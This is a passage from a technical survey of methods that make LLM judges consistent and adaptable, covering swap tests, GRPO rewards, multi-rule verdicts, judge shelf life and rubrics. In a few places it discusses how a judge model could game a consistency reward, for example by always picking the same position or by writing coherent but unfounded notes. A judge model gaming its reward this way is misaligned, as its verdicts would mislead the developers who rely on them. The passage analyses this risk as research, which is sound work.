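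Whitehouse and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter pairwise judge and found that taking the majority of 32 verdicts raised its accuracy on the whole of PPE, which also includes human preferences, from 69.6% to 70.4%. Averaging 32 scores for each answer helped the pointwise version far more, raising its accuracy from 57.8% to 70.0%. This was largely because a single run often gives both answers the same score, and averaging breaks most of these ties.

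*J4R* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger gain for comparisons. Taking the majority of 30 verdicts raised its 7-billion-parameter judge's score on JudgeBench from 56.9% to 64.9%. The 30 verdicts took about as much computation as one from RM-R1, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning judge that scored 54.3%. Part of the gain comes from the scoring method, which gives credit for a pair only if the judge gets it right in both orders. If each order produces the right verdict 70% of the time, one run per order is right in both only 49% of the time, while the majority of many runs is almost always right in both.

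### TrustJudge

A printed verdict hides how close the decision was. TrustJudge, the method that Wang and colleagues propose, adds up the probabilities behind the verdicts from the two orders:

m[k] = p₁[k] + p₂[−k]

Here k is 1 if the answer shown first wins, −1 if the other wins, and 0 for a tie. The minus sign in p₂[−k] matches up the answers after the swap. The verdict is the outcome with the largest total.

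Suppose a judge compares answers A and B in both orders. When A comes first, the judge gives A a probability of 0.70, B 0.20 and a tie 0.10. When B comes first, it gives A 0.35, B 0.55 and a tie 0.10. A simple method that uses only the two verdicts records a tie because they disagree. TrustJudge adds the probabilities from both orders, which gives 1.05 for A, 0.75 for B and 0.20 for a tie, so it picks A.

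For single scores, TrustJudge asks for a grade on a finer scale, such as 1 to 100, takes the mean and converts it back to the original scale:

S = [Σ s · exp(P(s)) / Σ exp(P(t))] × (b − a) / (b′ − a′)

The sums run over every score on the fine scale, which goes from a′ to b′, and the original scale goes from a to b. The formula as printed can't be quite what the program computes. If a judge were certain of a 90, that score would have a weight of exp(1), about 2.7, and each of the other 99 scores would have a weight of exp(0), or 1, so the mean would be about 51. In their description of the method, Wang and colleagues avoid this problem by first converting the probabilities to logits, the raw values from which a model computes probabilities. The formula's conversion to the original scale also lacks an offset, so a perfect 100 becomes about 4.04 on a five-point scale, but this doesn't affect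 which answer scores higher.

The table gives percentages before and after TrustJudge. The "before" columns use whole-number scores and the both-orders method that records disagreements as ties.

| Judge | Scores conflict with comparisons | Groups of five answers that violate transitivity | Comparisons that name the right winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 36.7 → 29.2 | 54.7 → 17.8 | 72.1 → 78.9 |
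| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.7 → 23.8 | 37.0 → 8.5 | 75.7 → 81.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 23.3 → 14.9 | 15.2 → 4.4 | 80.4 → 81.6 |
| GPT-4o | 28.0 → 22.6 | 24.3 → 6.0 | 78.7 → 81.5 |

Contradictions fell steeply and accuracy rose a little, but both changes happened partly because ties became rare. Most of the transitivity violations depended on ties, so a method that rarely declares a tie will produce few of them. The accuracy measure counts every tie as an error, so even picking a winner at random instead would raise accuracy, since the pick would be right half the time.

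An alternative version of TrustJudge keeps the verdict from whichever order has the lower perplexity, a measure of how surprising a model finds a text. In groups of four answers, this rule cut Llama-3.1-8B's violations from 20.3% to 6.6%, compared with 3.8% for adding the probabilities. The drop suggests how much the ties matter, because it isn't obvious why the less surprising order should give the better verdict. Any fixed rule for choosing between the two orders passes the swap test. Users who would rather know about close calls can set a margin below which TrustJudge still declares a tie.

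The single scores improve less. For Llama-3.1-70B, a weighted mean in the style of *G-Eval* cut the conflicts between scores and comparisons from 23.3% to 15.8%, and TrustJudge's refinements cut them by less than one further percentage point. On the five-point scale, TrustJudge's scores were closer to the reference than ordinary whole-number scores in 45% to 57% of cases, depending on the judge, which is hardly more than half.

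TrustJudge needs no training, but it requires the judge's probabilities, which the provider of a commercial model may not supply. The judge can still write a rationale, but the verdict combined from both answer orders may contradict the one the judge wrote in either order.

### Rewarding correct verdicts

Reinforcement learning changes the judge itself. J1 and J4R both build on a method called GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization). For each training pair, the judge writes several complete judgments, each with its reasoning and a verdict. A program gives each judgment a reward R, for instance 1 for the right verdict and 0 for the wrong one. It then calculates how far each reward lies above or below the group's average, in units of the group's standard deviation:

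advantage = (R − mean) / standard deviation

Training makes judgments with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Every token in a judgment has the same advantage, so training treats good and bad reasoning steps alike. A rationale that contains a false step but reaches the right verdict still receives full reward.

The method needs pairs of answers with a known winner. Whitehouse and colleagues made 22,000 pairs without human labels. For 17,000 real chat requests, a model wrote a distorted version of the request and answered that, so the losing answer was plausible but addressed the wrong question. For 5,000 maths problems, the losing answer had a wrong result. The researchers trained Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, and put both orders of each pair in the same training batch.

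They tried two rewards. The plain reward gives 1 for each correct verdict, regardless of the verdict in the other order. The consistency reward gives 1 only if the judge is correct in both orders. Their main models use the plain reward, and they report the consistency reward only for the 8-billion-parameter judge. The table shows percentages on PPE Correctness and includes EvalPlanner, a judge of the same size that an earlier team trained on the same pairs with DPO, which trains a model on a fixed set of good and bad judgments. The column for pairs wrong in both orders is calculated from the published accuracies. The last three columns don't quite add up to 100, probably because some outputs contained no readable verdict.

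| Judge | Right, average of both orders | Right in both | Wrong in both | Verdict changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, untrained | 54.4 | 30.2 | 21.4 | 44.1 |
| EvalPlanner-8B | 52.7 | 37.3 | 31.9 | 25.7 |
| J1-8B, plain reward | 58.8 | 39.1 | 21.5 | 36.8 |
| J1-8B, consistency reward | 58.3 | 43.9 | 27.3 | 28.7 |
| J1-70B, plain reward | 72.6 | 61.2 | 16.0 | 21.9 |

EvalPlanner contradicts itself far less often than the untrained model and is slightly less accurate, so consistency can improve while accuracy doesn't.

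The consistency reward had a similar effect. It made the 8-billion-parameter judge change its verdict less often, but the share of pairs it got wrong in both orders rose by 5.8 points, while the share it got right in both rose by only 4.8. The reward's design would explain this. Under the plain reward, a judge that always picks the first answer is right in one of the two orders and gets half the available reward. Under the consistency reward it gets nothing, the same as a judge that is wrong in both orders. An uncertain judge therefore does best to choose the same answer in both orders, even though that answer is sometimes wrong. On JudgeBench the effect was more favourable, with pairs right in both orders rising from 42.0% to 45.4% and pairs wrong in both from 27.5% to 28.5%. But JudgeBench has only 350 pairs, so these changes amount to about 12 and 4 pairs.

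The trained judges write about 500 tokens of reasoning per comparison. Whitehouse and colleagues report that the judges learn to set out criteria, write a reference answer and check the answers against it. The training prompt already asks for criteria, a detailed comparison and, where helpful, a reference answer, so this behavior isn't entirely learned. The reasoning gives readers more to check, but the training doesn't reward judges for faithfully showing how they reached their verdicts.

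### Scoring one answer at a time

A judge that scores one answer at a time can't have position bias. Whitehouse and colleagues trained a pointwise J1 on the same pairs. It gives each answer a score from 0 to 10, in steps of a tenth. During training, it received a reward of 1 when the better answer in a pair got the higher score, so the training data didn't need a reference score for each answer.

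They report that their best pairwise judge remained inconsistent in up to 20% of cases, while the pointwise judge gave tied scores in as few as 9%. The detailed figures for the 70-billion-parameter pairwise judge are slightly higher, at 21.9% on PPE Correctness and 20.6% on JudgeBench. The low tie rates are for the 8-billion-parameter pointwise judge, which tied in 9.4% and 8.0% of cases on the same benchmarks. The larger pointwise judge tied in 13.7% and 16.6%.

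Whitehouse and colleagues also conclude that the pointwise judge is more accurate, because it was right on 53.8% of PPE Correctness pairs, while the best pairwise judge of that size was right in both orders on 43.9%. That comparison favours the pointwise judge, because a pairwise judge that guesses is right in both orders a quarter of the time, while a pointwise judge with random scores ranks the pair correctly about half the time. If ties count as half a point and the pairwise judge's results are averaged over the two orders, both kinds of judge score about 58% for the small models and 72% for the large ones. Scoring answers separately removes the contradictions with little loss of accuracy, but it doesn't make the judge better at telling good answers from bad.

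### Treating two orders as one problem

Ordinary GRPO treats the two orders of a pair as unrelated questions, which matters most when position alone determines the judge's choice. Suppose the judge writes 16 judgments with the better answer first and 16 with it second, and picks the first answer every time. The rewards within each group of 16 are equal, so no judgment is above or below its group's average, and the judge learns nothing from the pair.

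Xu and colleagues add a comparison across both groups:

advantage = (R − mean of all 32) / (standard deviation of all 32) + (R − mean of its order) / (standard deviation of its order)

In the example, half of the 32 verdicts are right, so the joint term is +1 for each right verdict and −1 for each wrong one. Training now discourages the judge from favouring the first position. The term for the separate orders is zero divided by zero, which a program has to treat as zero, so it contributes nothing here.

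The separate term matters when the bias is partial. If the judge is right in 12 of 16 judgments in the first order and 4 of 16 in the second, the joint term alone gives every right verdict +1. With both terms, a right verdict gets about +1.6 in the first order and +2.7 in the second, so training reinforces right verdicts more strongly in the order where the judge usually fails.

Xu and colleagues started from CompassJudger-7B, an already specialised judge, and compared several ways of training it further. For training data, they collected about 10,000 pairs of right and wrong answers to maths problems and reading-comprehension questions. The reward is 1 for the right verdict, plus 0.5 if the output has the required format or minus 0.5 if it doesn't. The table gives percentages on JudgeBench, with the last two columns calculated from the others.

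| Further training | Same choice in both orders | Right in both | Wrong in both | Right, average of both orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.9 | 49.1 | 19.7 | 64.7 |
| Imitating a larger model's judgments | 62.9 | 42.9 | 20.0 | 61.4 |
| DPO | 68.3 | 46.6 | 21.7 | 62.4 |
| GRPO, both orders as separate examples | 77.7 | 51.7 | 26.0 | 62.9 |
| J4R, joint term only | 69.4 | 49.1 | 20.3 | 64.4 |
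| J4R, both terms | 81.1 | 56.9 | 24.3 | 66.3 |

J4R has the best consistency and accuracy in the table, and it took half the training time of GRPO with separate examples. The share of pairs judged correctly in both orders rose by 7.7 points, but this measure rises almost automatically with consistency. The average accuracy of the two orders rose by only 1.6 points, which could be chance on 350 pairs. The pattern was the same on ReasoningJudgeBench, a set of 1,483 harder pairs that Xu and colleagues built, where average accuracy rose from 53.4% to 54.8% and consistency from 68.6% to 80.5%.

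J4R mostly turns contradictions between the two answer orders into consistent verdicts, somewhat more of them right than wrong. This is a small improvement for someone who runs the judge once per pair. Someone who runs both orders and discards disagreements gets many more usable verdicts, but each one is about as likely to be wrong as before. The judgments also grew nearly 50% longer during training, though nobody tested whether the extra text made them better explanations. The focus on reasoning also made the judge less accurate on two sets of chat answers.

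### Can a judge earn the reward by being consistently wrong?

A judge could easily earn a reward for consistency alone, for instance by always picking the longer answer. J1's consistency reward and J4R's reward both depend on the right verdict, so a judge that is wrong in both orders of the answers earns nothing for its verdicts. Neither reward adds a penalty for being consistently wrong. If all 32 of J4R's judgments on a pair are wrong in the same way, every advantage is zero and the pair doesn't change the judge.

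*MJ1* (Kumar, Feng and Tang, 2026) trains a judge with separate rewards for consistency and correctness. The judge compares answers that contain images. It describes the images, lists the claims in each answer, checks them against its descriptions and then scores both answers. To test consistency, the program swaps the answers and the judge's notes on them, deletes the evaluation and has the judge write that part again. The reward adds up to 0.2 for format, 1 for a correct verdict and 1 for preferring the same answer after the swap. Apart from the format score, the judge therefore earns as much for picking the wrong answer both times as for picking the right answer first and changing its choice after the swap.

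To discourage judgments that are consistent but wrong, training gives the highest reward to those that are both right and stable, and it skips pairs on which every original judgment was wrong. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that a model could still, in principle, put on "consistency theater" by writing coherent notes that ignore the images and still flip correctly when the answers are swapped. They consider this difficult because the model must commit to its descriptions before it compares the answers. Before they introduced the consistency reward, the judge chose the first answer about twice as often as the second, and afterwards nearly equally often. The finished judge was 77.0% accurate on a benchmark of 4,000 image-related pairs, more accurate than Gemini-3-Pro. That result reflects the whole method, including the structured notes and an initial round of imitation, so it doesn't show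 how much the consistency reward contributed.

### One verdict on many rules

A judge can also contradict itself when it applies a long list of rules. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, asked judges whether chatbot replies broke any of 57 rules, a simplified version of OpenAI's document on how its models should behave. They then asked about each rule in a separate prompt. In one case, a chatbot told a parent that melatonin is generally safe for a ten-year-old and advised trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 judged that this reply broke the rule against regulated advice when given that rule alone, but found no violation when given all 57.

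A judge's verdict can be scored as 1 for a violation, ½ for unsure and 0 for no violation. Breaking one rule breaks the set, so the verdict on the whole set should equal the highest verdict on any single rule. For the six judges in the study, the two differed in roughly 10% to 30% of cases with two rules and 40% to 80% with all 57. The judges were nearly always more lenient when they saw the whole set than when they judged one rule at a time.

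The judge's written reasons don't reveal this inconsistency. When Liao and colleagues required a judge to list a verdict on every rule before its overall verdict, the overall verdict almost always matched the list, so a reader would see a complete and orderly rationale. The contradiction appeared only when the list was compared with the verdicts the same judge gave when asked about each rule in a separate prompt.

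Liao and colleagues trained Gemma-4-31B with GRPO to make its overall verdicts agree with its verdicts on single rules. They first recorded the untrained model's verdict on each rule twice, because the verdicts vary. From these they estimated how likely each overall verdict was to match the highest single verdict, and used that probability as the reward. They added smaller rewards for a complete and coherent list, and a penalty that keeps the model close to its original behaviour. Without the penalty, the model could have earned the reward by changing its verdicts on single rules.

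On new cases, inconsistency fell from 0.709 to 0.375. The trained model changed 36.4% of its overall verdicts but only 3.7% of its verdicts on single rules. Its reasoning also grew from an average of 1,600 tokens to 2,200, and Liao and colleagues observed that the model considered each rule in more depth. In this respect, its explanations seem to have improved along with its consistency.

The reward measures how well the model agrees with its own earlier verdicts, not whether those verdicts are accurate, and the study has no correct answers to check against. If the untrained model misreads a rule, training spreads the mistake to the overall verdict, so a consistently wrong judge would receive the maximum reward. The target may also be too strict. If a judge wrongly reports a violation on just 2% of single rules, and the errors are independent, it will report at least one false violation in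 68% of cases with 57 rules. Many of the rules on which the judges became lenient concern style, such as being concise or creative, and the lenient verdict may be the sensible one for those rules. Liao and colleagues say that training the single verdicts to match the overall one would be equally valid, and that developers should make the choice openly.

### Fine-tuned judges and their base models

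In all these experiments, developers test a method on their own judges. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* compares six published fine-tuned judges with the general models they were fine-tuned from. The table shows each model's instability (IPI) on SAGE's hard set.

| Base model | Instability | Fine-tuned judge | Instability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.687 | M-Prometheus-3B | 0.490 |
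| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.687 | JudgeLRM-3B | 0.757 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.815 | M-Prometheus-7B | 0.528 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.815 | JudgeLRM-7B | 0.643 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.765 | Prometheus-2-7B | 0.592 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.573 | Skywork-Critic-8B | 0.440 |

Five of the six judges became more consistent. The exception, JudgeLRM-3B, became less consistent on factual questions, precise instructions and staying on topic, but slightly more consistent on maths and safety. According to the study, the cause is human biases in JudgeLRM's training data, which a small model may copy more readily than a large one. Size can't be the whole explanation, since M-Prometheus-3B has the same base model and improved. JudgeLRM's developers trained it with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, so reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee consistency.

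Even JudgeLRM-7B's improvement may depend on the test. Xu and colleagues found that it chose the same answer in both orders on 54.3% of ReasoningJudgeBench pairs, compared with 57.8% for its base model. They noted that it often failed to produce the required output format, which may have lowered its result.

The comparison covers only consistency, so it doesn't show whether the fine-tuned judges also became more accurate. The improved scores are still poor. A judge that picked one of the two answers at random would have an instability of 0.5, so M-Prometheus-7B went from strongly preferring one position to being about as consistent as random choice. Qwen3-4B, a newer general-purpose model, scored 0.388 on the same set, better than all six specialised judges.

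## How well specialised judges handle new tasks and new models

Developers usually test a fine-tuned judge on material much like its training data, but users may give it other tasks, and the models it grades keep changing. Flexibility can mean applying criteria, or answering in a format, that was absent from the judge's training. It can also mean judging new questions or answers from models released after the judge, or changing procedure partway through a judgment, as an agentic judge does when it runs a program before deciding. A judge can have one of these abilities without the others. For example, Prometheus can apply a rubric that a user has just written, but its first version fails badly when it has to choose between two answers.

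### Fine-tuned judges outside their own format

Huang, Qu and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation*, were the first to argue systematically against using fine-tuned judges as general substitutes for a strong prompted model. They tested four published judges, each with 7 or 13 billion parameters, on one another's test sets. The first two columns of figures below give accuracy in per cent, and the last gives the correlation with the reference scores.

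| Judge | Trained to | JudgeLM's pairs | PandaLM's pairs | Prometheus's scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM-7B | Compare | 82.4 | 68.2 | 0.398 |
| PandaLM-7B | Compare | 66.4 | 69.0 | 0.417 |
| Auto-J-13B | Compare and score | 77.8 | 72.2 | 0.614 |
| Prometheus-13B | Score | 24.6 | 29.0 | 0.864 |
| GPT-4 | (prompted only) | 84.2 | 75.8 | 0.742 |

Prometheus did worst when it had to compare answers. When the researchers had it score each answer separately and then compared the scores, its accuracy on JudgeLM's pairs rose from 24.6% to 54.2%, so the comparison format caused much of the failure. The judges trained to compare answers did better on each other's pairs, and Auto-J beat PandaLM on PandaLM's own test. Prometheus beat GPT-4 only on its own test, which its developers had built in much the same way as its training data.

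All four judges were trained on single-turn conversations. On MT-Bench, which has two turns, they scored between 48.7% and 55.2%, while GPT-4 scored 66.9%. On the adversarial parts of LLMBar, where the worse answer looks more polished, they scored between 16.5% and 46.8%, which is worse than guessing, while GPT-4 scored between 64.2% and 76.6%. PandaLM was at a particular disadvantage because it learned from GPT-3.5's verdicts, and these LLMBar pairs were filtered against ChatGPT-based judges.

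The best evidence that fine-tuning itself did damage is that the judges ignored some instructions. When prompted to reason before deciding, JudgeLM and PandaLM kept to their trained output format and wrote no reasoning. Prompts specific to factual accuracy or toxicity hardly changed the results of Auto-J and Prometheus, and Huang and colleagues conclude that these judges had lost their general ability to follow instructions. That conclusion is too strong for Auto-J, whose accuracy on a set of safety comparisons rose from 71.8% to 86.9% with a prompt about safety. Adding worked examples lowered JudgeLM's accuracy on its own test by 14 points, but it also lowered GPT-4's on PandaLM's test by 11, so JudgeLM's drop is weak evidence of damage from fine-tuning.

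Huang and colleagues argue that a fine-tuned judge has become a task-specific classifier, a program that sorts inputs into fixed categories. As evidence, they trained DeBERTa on the same data as JudgeLM. DeBERTa is about 20 times smaller and can't write text, but it reached 81.3% on JudgeLM's test, almost the same as JudgeLM. This shows that the test doesn't require a large model's abilities, though JudgeLM might still have them. The study also compares small judges with GPT-4 rather than with the models they were fine-tuned from, so it can't fully separate the effect of fine-tuning from the effect of size.

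One remedy is to use the cheap specialised judge only for familiar cases. A program measures how spread out the judge's probabilities are as it writes, subtracts the same measure for the base model, and sends GPT-4 the half of the cases in which the judge is less confident. With JudgeLM as the judge, this raised average accuracy over four test sets from 69.7% to 77.5%, close to the 78.9% GPT-4 achieved alone, with half as many GPT-4 calls.

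### What later judges have overcome

Developers have since largely solved the problem of judges that handle only one format. Prometheus 2 merges a model trained to score answers with one trained to compare them. In *Foundational Automatic Evaluators*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) trained judges called FARE on 2.5 million examples of five tasks: comparing two answers, scoring one, finding a faulty step, and checking an answer with or without a reference. The 20-billion-parameter version beat gpt-oss-20B, the general model it started from, on all five of the study's pairwise benchmarks. The gain was 15 points on a test of tool use, where it slightly outperformed GPT-5, but less than 3 points on PPE Correctness. On JudgeBench, where a judge had to pick the right answer in both orders of presentation, it scored 64.3%, compared with 84.9% for GPT-5.

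Specialised judges still have trouble with unfamiliar criteria. *Multi-Crit* (2025) tested models that judge answers about images, using several criteria that can conflict. Fine-tuning improved their assessment of visual grounding (whether an answer fits the image), but the improvement did not extend to the full range of criteria. *Multi-Crit* attributes this to training on overall preferences with only a few prompt templates.

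A judge trained for one fixed criterion can beat the largest models. In *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges*, Zangooei, Robati Shirzad and colleagues (2026) trained a separate set of add-on weights for Qwen3-8B on each of six yes-or-no criteria, such as whether a reply contains a hallucination. For each labelled answer, another model wrote a version that differed as little as possible but deserved the opposite label, and a third model checked it. Each judge learned both to label single answers and to pick the answer in each pair that met the criterion. The judges averaged 90.4 on macro-F1, a measure out of 100 that gives both labels equal weight, compared with 78.6 for Gemini 3.6 Flash and 76.1 for GPT 5.6.

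The trained judge had an advantage in this comparison because it had learned each dataset's thresholds from labelled examples, while the large models had only a prompt. On the criterion of whether an answer seems AI-written, GPT 5.6 scored 35.9 and the untrained Qwen3-8B scored 64.0. The larger model's lower score suggests that it applied a different threshold from the dataset's. A trained judge suits a company that checks the same six criteria every day, but adding a seventh would require new training.

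Adapting a broader judge can take little data. *JudgePanel* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports training a 14-billion-parameter judge and then adjusting it with 200 to 500 labelled examples from a source related to each benchmark. Accuracy rose from 74.5% to 77.9% on JudgeBench and by 1 to 2.5 points on three other benchmarks. The study also found that specialised judges did not consistently beat general models. Skywork-Critic-70B, a specialised judge, did about as well as the general model DeepSeek-R1-70B on RewardBench but scored 11 points lower on RM-Bench.

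### Answers from newer models

A judge can become outdated even if its task and criteria stay the same, because the models it grades improve. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) simulated this in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* by sorting the models that wrote the answers into a weak, mostly older group and a strong, mostly newer one. On DeepScaleR, a set of 40,000 olympiad-style maths problems, the weak models solved 17% to 26% and the strong ones 42% to 50%. Each test pair held one right and one wrong answer from the same model, so that the judge couldn't rely on differences in style between models.

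Write Acc_strong(J_weak) for the accuracy, on strong models' answers, of a judge trained on weak models' answers. The study's main measures are then

future-proofing = Acc_strong(J_weak) − Acc_weak(J_weak)

refresh advantage = Acc_strong(J_strong) − Acc_strong(J_weak)

backward compatibility = Acc_weak(J_strong) − Acc_weak(J_weak)

Another measure, question generalisation, is a judge's accuracy on questions it did not see in training minus its accuracy on questions it did see. The answers are new in both cases.

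Singh and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B, Ministral-8B and Mistral-24B in three ways: by imitating correct judgments from GPT-4o, with DPO on correct and incorrect judgments, and with both objectives. The table shows the results of the combined method on maths questions new to the judge. A judgment counts as correct only if the judge is right with the two answers shown in both orders, so guessing would give 25%.

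| Judge | Untrained: weak answers | Untrained: strong answers | Trained on weak: weak answers | Trained on weak: strong answers | Trained on strong: weak answers | Trained on strong: strong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30.8 | 27.8 | 58.5 | 55.3 | 57.6 | 59.3 |
| Ministral-8B | 33.8 | 29.1 | 56.7 | 53.3 | 58.8 | 60.9 |
| Mistral-24B | 40.8 | 38.0 | 71.4 | 65.2 | 68.5 | 71.1 |

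The trained judges lost accuracy on stronger models' answers (negative future-proofing) in all nine combinations of model and training method, by 0.9 to 6.2 points. Singh and colleagues conclude that such judges do not generalise reliably to stronger models. But untrained models lost 3.5 points on average, almost as much as the trained judges' 3.6, so the whole drop could be because stronger models' answers are harder to judge.

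The refresh advantage is better evidence because it compares two judges on the same answers. It was positive in every case, ranging from 0.3 to 7.6 points and averaging about 4. Training a judge on old answers therefore has a disadvantage, but it is still far better than no training, since these judges beat their untrained versions on the strong answers by 6 to 28 points.

New judges do almost as well as old ones on old answers. Backward compatibility averaged about −1 point and ranged from −3.3 to 2.1. On MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions from 14 fields, the refresh advantage was smaller, between 1.3 and 4.4 points, and new judges did about as well as old ones on the weak answers.

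New questions were a bigger problem for the judges than new models. On maths, judges lost about 5 points on average when they had not seen the question in training, and Mistral-24B lost up to 10. The untrained models did about equally well on both sets of questions, so question difficulty can't explain the gap. A likely reason is that judges memorise the right results for training questions, which doesn't help with new ones.

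Singh and colleagues also took the judges trained with DPO on weak answers and trained them further on strong ones. They report that this nearly removes the advantage of retraining from scratch for two of the three models. Their accuracy figures for new questions don't support that, because the updated judges remained about 4 points behind the retrained ones on strong answers. Ministral-8B's future-proofing score improved from −1.6 to −0.4, but only because its accuracy fell on weak answers while staying at 55% on strong ones. The updated judges had less training on strong answers than the retrained ones, so a longer update might have closed the gap.

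### Judges that learn from their own cases

A judge can also adapt without any change to its weights. In *Becoming Experienced Judges*, Jwa, Ahn and colleagues (2025) give the judge general instructions, called a meta-prompt. For each case, the judge uses the meta-prompt to write specific criteria and steps, gives its verdict, and then writes feedback on its own judgment. After every four cases, it uses this feedback to revise the meta-prompt, without ever seeing a correct answer.

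The cheaper, selective version first uses an ordinary prompt to get a verdict on the answers in both orders. It keeps the verdicts if they match and applies the learning procedure only if they contradict each other. The table shows GPT-4.1's results on two benchmarks of answers about images, in per cent, and the cost relative to a single ordinary verdict.

| Method | VL-RewardBench: accuracy | Same choice in both orders | Right in both | Multimodal RewardBench: accuracy | Same choice in both orders | Right in both | Cost |
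|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 62.9 | 80.1 | 52.9 | 80.8 | 86.3 | 74.7 | 1.0 |
| Criteria for each case, no learning | 66.1 | 72.7 | 52.9 | 81.5 | 86.5 | 74.2 | 2.5 |
| Learning from every case | 74.5 | 80.5 | 64.6 | 79.9 | 84.6 | 72.7 | 10.9 |
| Selective learning | 67.6 | 94.0 | 64.8 | 83.6 | 94.7 | 80.8 | 3.9 |

Writing new criteria for each case, a form of flexibility, made the judge less consistent on VL-RewardBench but did not change its consistency on the other benchmark. Selective learning more than made up for the loss. Because it does not change stable verdicts, all of its improvement comes from cases where GPT-4.1's verdicts had contradicted each other. On VL-RewardBench, about 60% of these cases became right in both orders and about 10% became wrong in both. On the other benchmark, the figures were about 45% and 17%.

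The selective version can't correct a verdict that is wrong in both orders, because it never revisits such a case. That may be why learning from every case was more accurate on VL-RewardBench, even though its consistency hardly improved. But on the other benchmark, learning from every case did slightly worse than the ordinary prompt.

The benefit also depends on the model. Gemini 2.5 Pro, already a strong judge, gained 1.4 points of accuracy on VL-RewardBench and 0.7 on the other set. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 47.3% to 70.3% on VL-RewardBench, at 15 times the ordinary cost, because it contradicted itself on about half the pairs. Its starting accuracy was below 50% on a choice between two answers, which suggests that some of its original outputs were unusable. If so, part of the gain came from fixing their format. The method often failed with the open model Qwen3-VL-235B because the model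 did not write valid evaluation prompts.

A meta-prompt is easier to inspect than a change in weights. In one revision, the judge added an instruction to penalise both exaggerations and omissions, and a person could read that instruction and reject it. But the judge's standard changes during a run, so the verdict on an answer may depend on which cases came before it. Jwa and colleagues shuffled the cases three times and found that overall accuracy barely changed, though individual verdicts could still have changed in ways that cancelled out.

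### Does consistency training make a judge rigid?

*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* found that most of the fine-tuned judges it compared were more consistent than the models they started from. Many fine-tuned judges handle unfamiliar tasks badly, but their consistency may not be the cause. A typical fine-tuned judge has also learned from narrow data and in one output format, and either could explain the problem.

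Format has the clearest effect. In *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Enhanced Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge*, Wu, Kan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-VL-30B to answer yes-or-no questions about single images, such as whether an image is safe or matches its caption. They trained one version on labels with supervised fine-tuning. They trained the other with reinforcement learning to write its reasoning before answering, and rewarded it for the correct label and the required format. The two versions had nearly the same average macro-F1 score, about 80, on the six kinds of task used in training.

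The researchers then asked both judges to choose between two images, on the same questions of safety and matching. On safety, the supervised judge scored 49.4, far below the untrained model's 73.1, and the judge that reasoned scored 82.2. On matching, the supervised judge scored 55.8, the untrained model 59.4 and the judge that reasoned 60.6. This is stronger evidence than the comparison with GPT-4, because all three judges use the same underlying model. It doesn't show whether the reasoning or the reinforcement learning kept the second judge from falling below the untrained model, because Wu and colleagues changed both at once.

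Training on labels alone can improve a judge on a new dataset when the format stays the same. In *Lost in Translation* (2026), Qwen3-VL-8B was trained on one multilingual set of paired answers, using the verdicts but no reasoning, and improved by 14% on another.

Zangooei and colleagues test transfer in the other direction, from comparing answers to labelling single ones. To isolate the effect of format, they use one base model and build the pairs from the same labelled answers. Judges trained only to compare answers scored 75.9 when labelling single ones, hardly better than the untrained model's 74.5, while judges trained on single answers scored 87.9. The training in comparison did not carry over, although it did no harm on average. Training on both formats gave the best result, 90.4, so learning a second format need not weaken the first.

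Training on narrow data can harm a judge even when the format stays the same. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) fine-tuned two small models to find the step at which an AI agent's work went wrong, and both reached nearly 100% accuracy. When the record was changed but the faulty step was left untouched, the fine-tuned judges' accuracy fell by between 31 and 99 points, while the accuracy of Qwen3-8B before fine-tuning fell by only 4.5 points. The fine-tuned judges had learned to rely on where the reasoning in the record stopped. The shelf-life study isolates a milder form of this problem by varying only whose answers the judge trains on.

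Evidence against the consistency reward itself is much weaker. The last of *FairJudge*'s three training stages rewards consistency between the judge's scores and its comparisons. Leaving it out lowered agreement with the reference verdicts by 2.0 to 2.7 points on all three test sets, though those sets resemble the training data and so hardly test flexibility. J1-8B was about as accurate on PPE Correctness with a consistency reward as without one. J4R, from Xu and colleagues, became less accurate on chat answers, but its narrow training data could explain that equally well.

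None of these studies trains two judges on the same data and format, with a consistency reward for only one, and then tests both on new criteria and newer models. There is no obvious reason why a reward for ignoring the order of the answers should harm flexibility, since the order is irrelevant under any criteria. A reward for matching the judge's own earlier verdicts, like the one Liao and colleagues used for long lists of rules, seems riskier because it could preserve an old reading of a rule after users' needs have changed.

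## Fixed rubrics and the freedom to adapt

A developer can change the criteria a judge applies without retraining it, by giving it a different rubric. A rubric can make the judge easier to understand, because readers can see the standard before any verdict, and more consistent, because the judge is given the same standard in every case. But the author of a fixed rubric has to choose the criteria without knowing what the answers will contain.

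### Who writes the rubric, and when

People write many rubrics by hand, such as teachers' marking schemes for exams and the criteria physicians wrote for each conversation in HealthBench. This takes expert time, and the rubric may still leave out part of the standard. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that judges came closest to human raters where a rubric described something visible in the text being graded. They did worse where the raters seemed to rely on unwritten conventions, such as comparing a language learner's essay with those of other learners. The study could not rule out other causes, such as a reluctance to give top grades.

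A model can also write the rubric. If it writes one rubric per question, before seeing any answers, the same criteria apply to every answer to that question. If it writes a new rubric for each pair after reading both answers, the criteria can address the exact points where the answers differ, but they may change from one pair to the next.

### Situational preference

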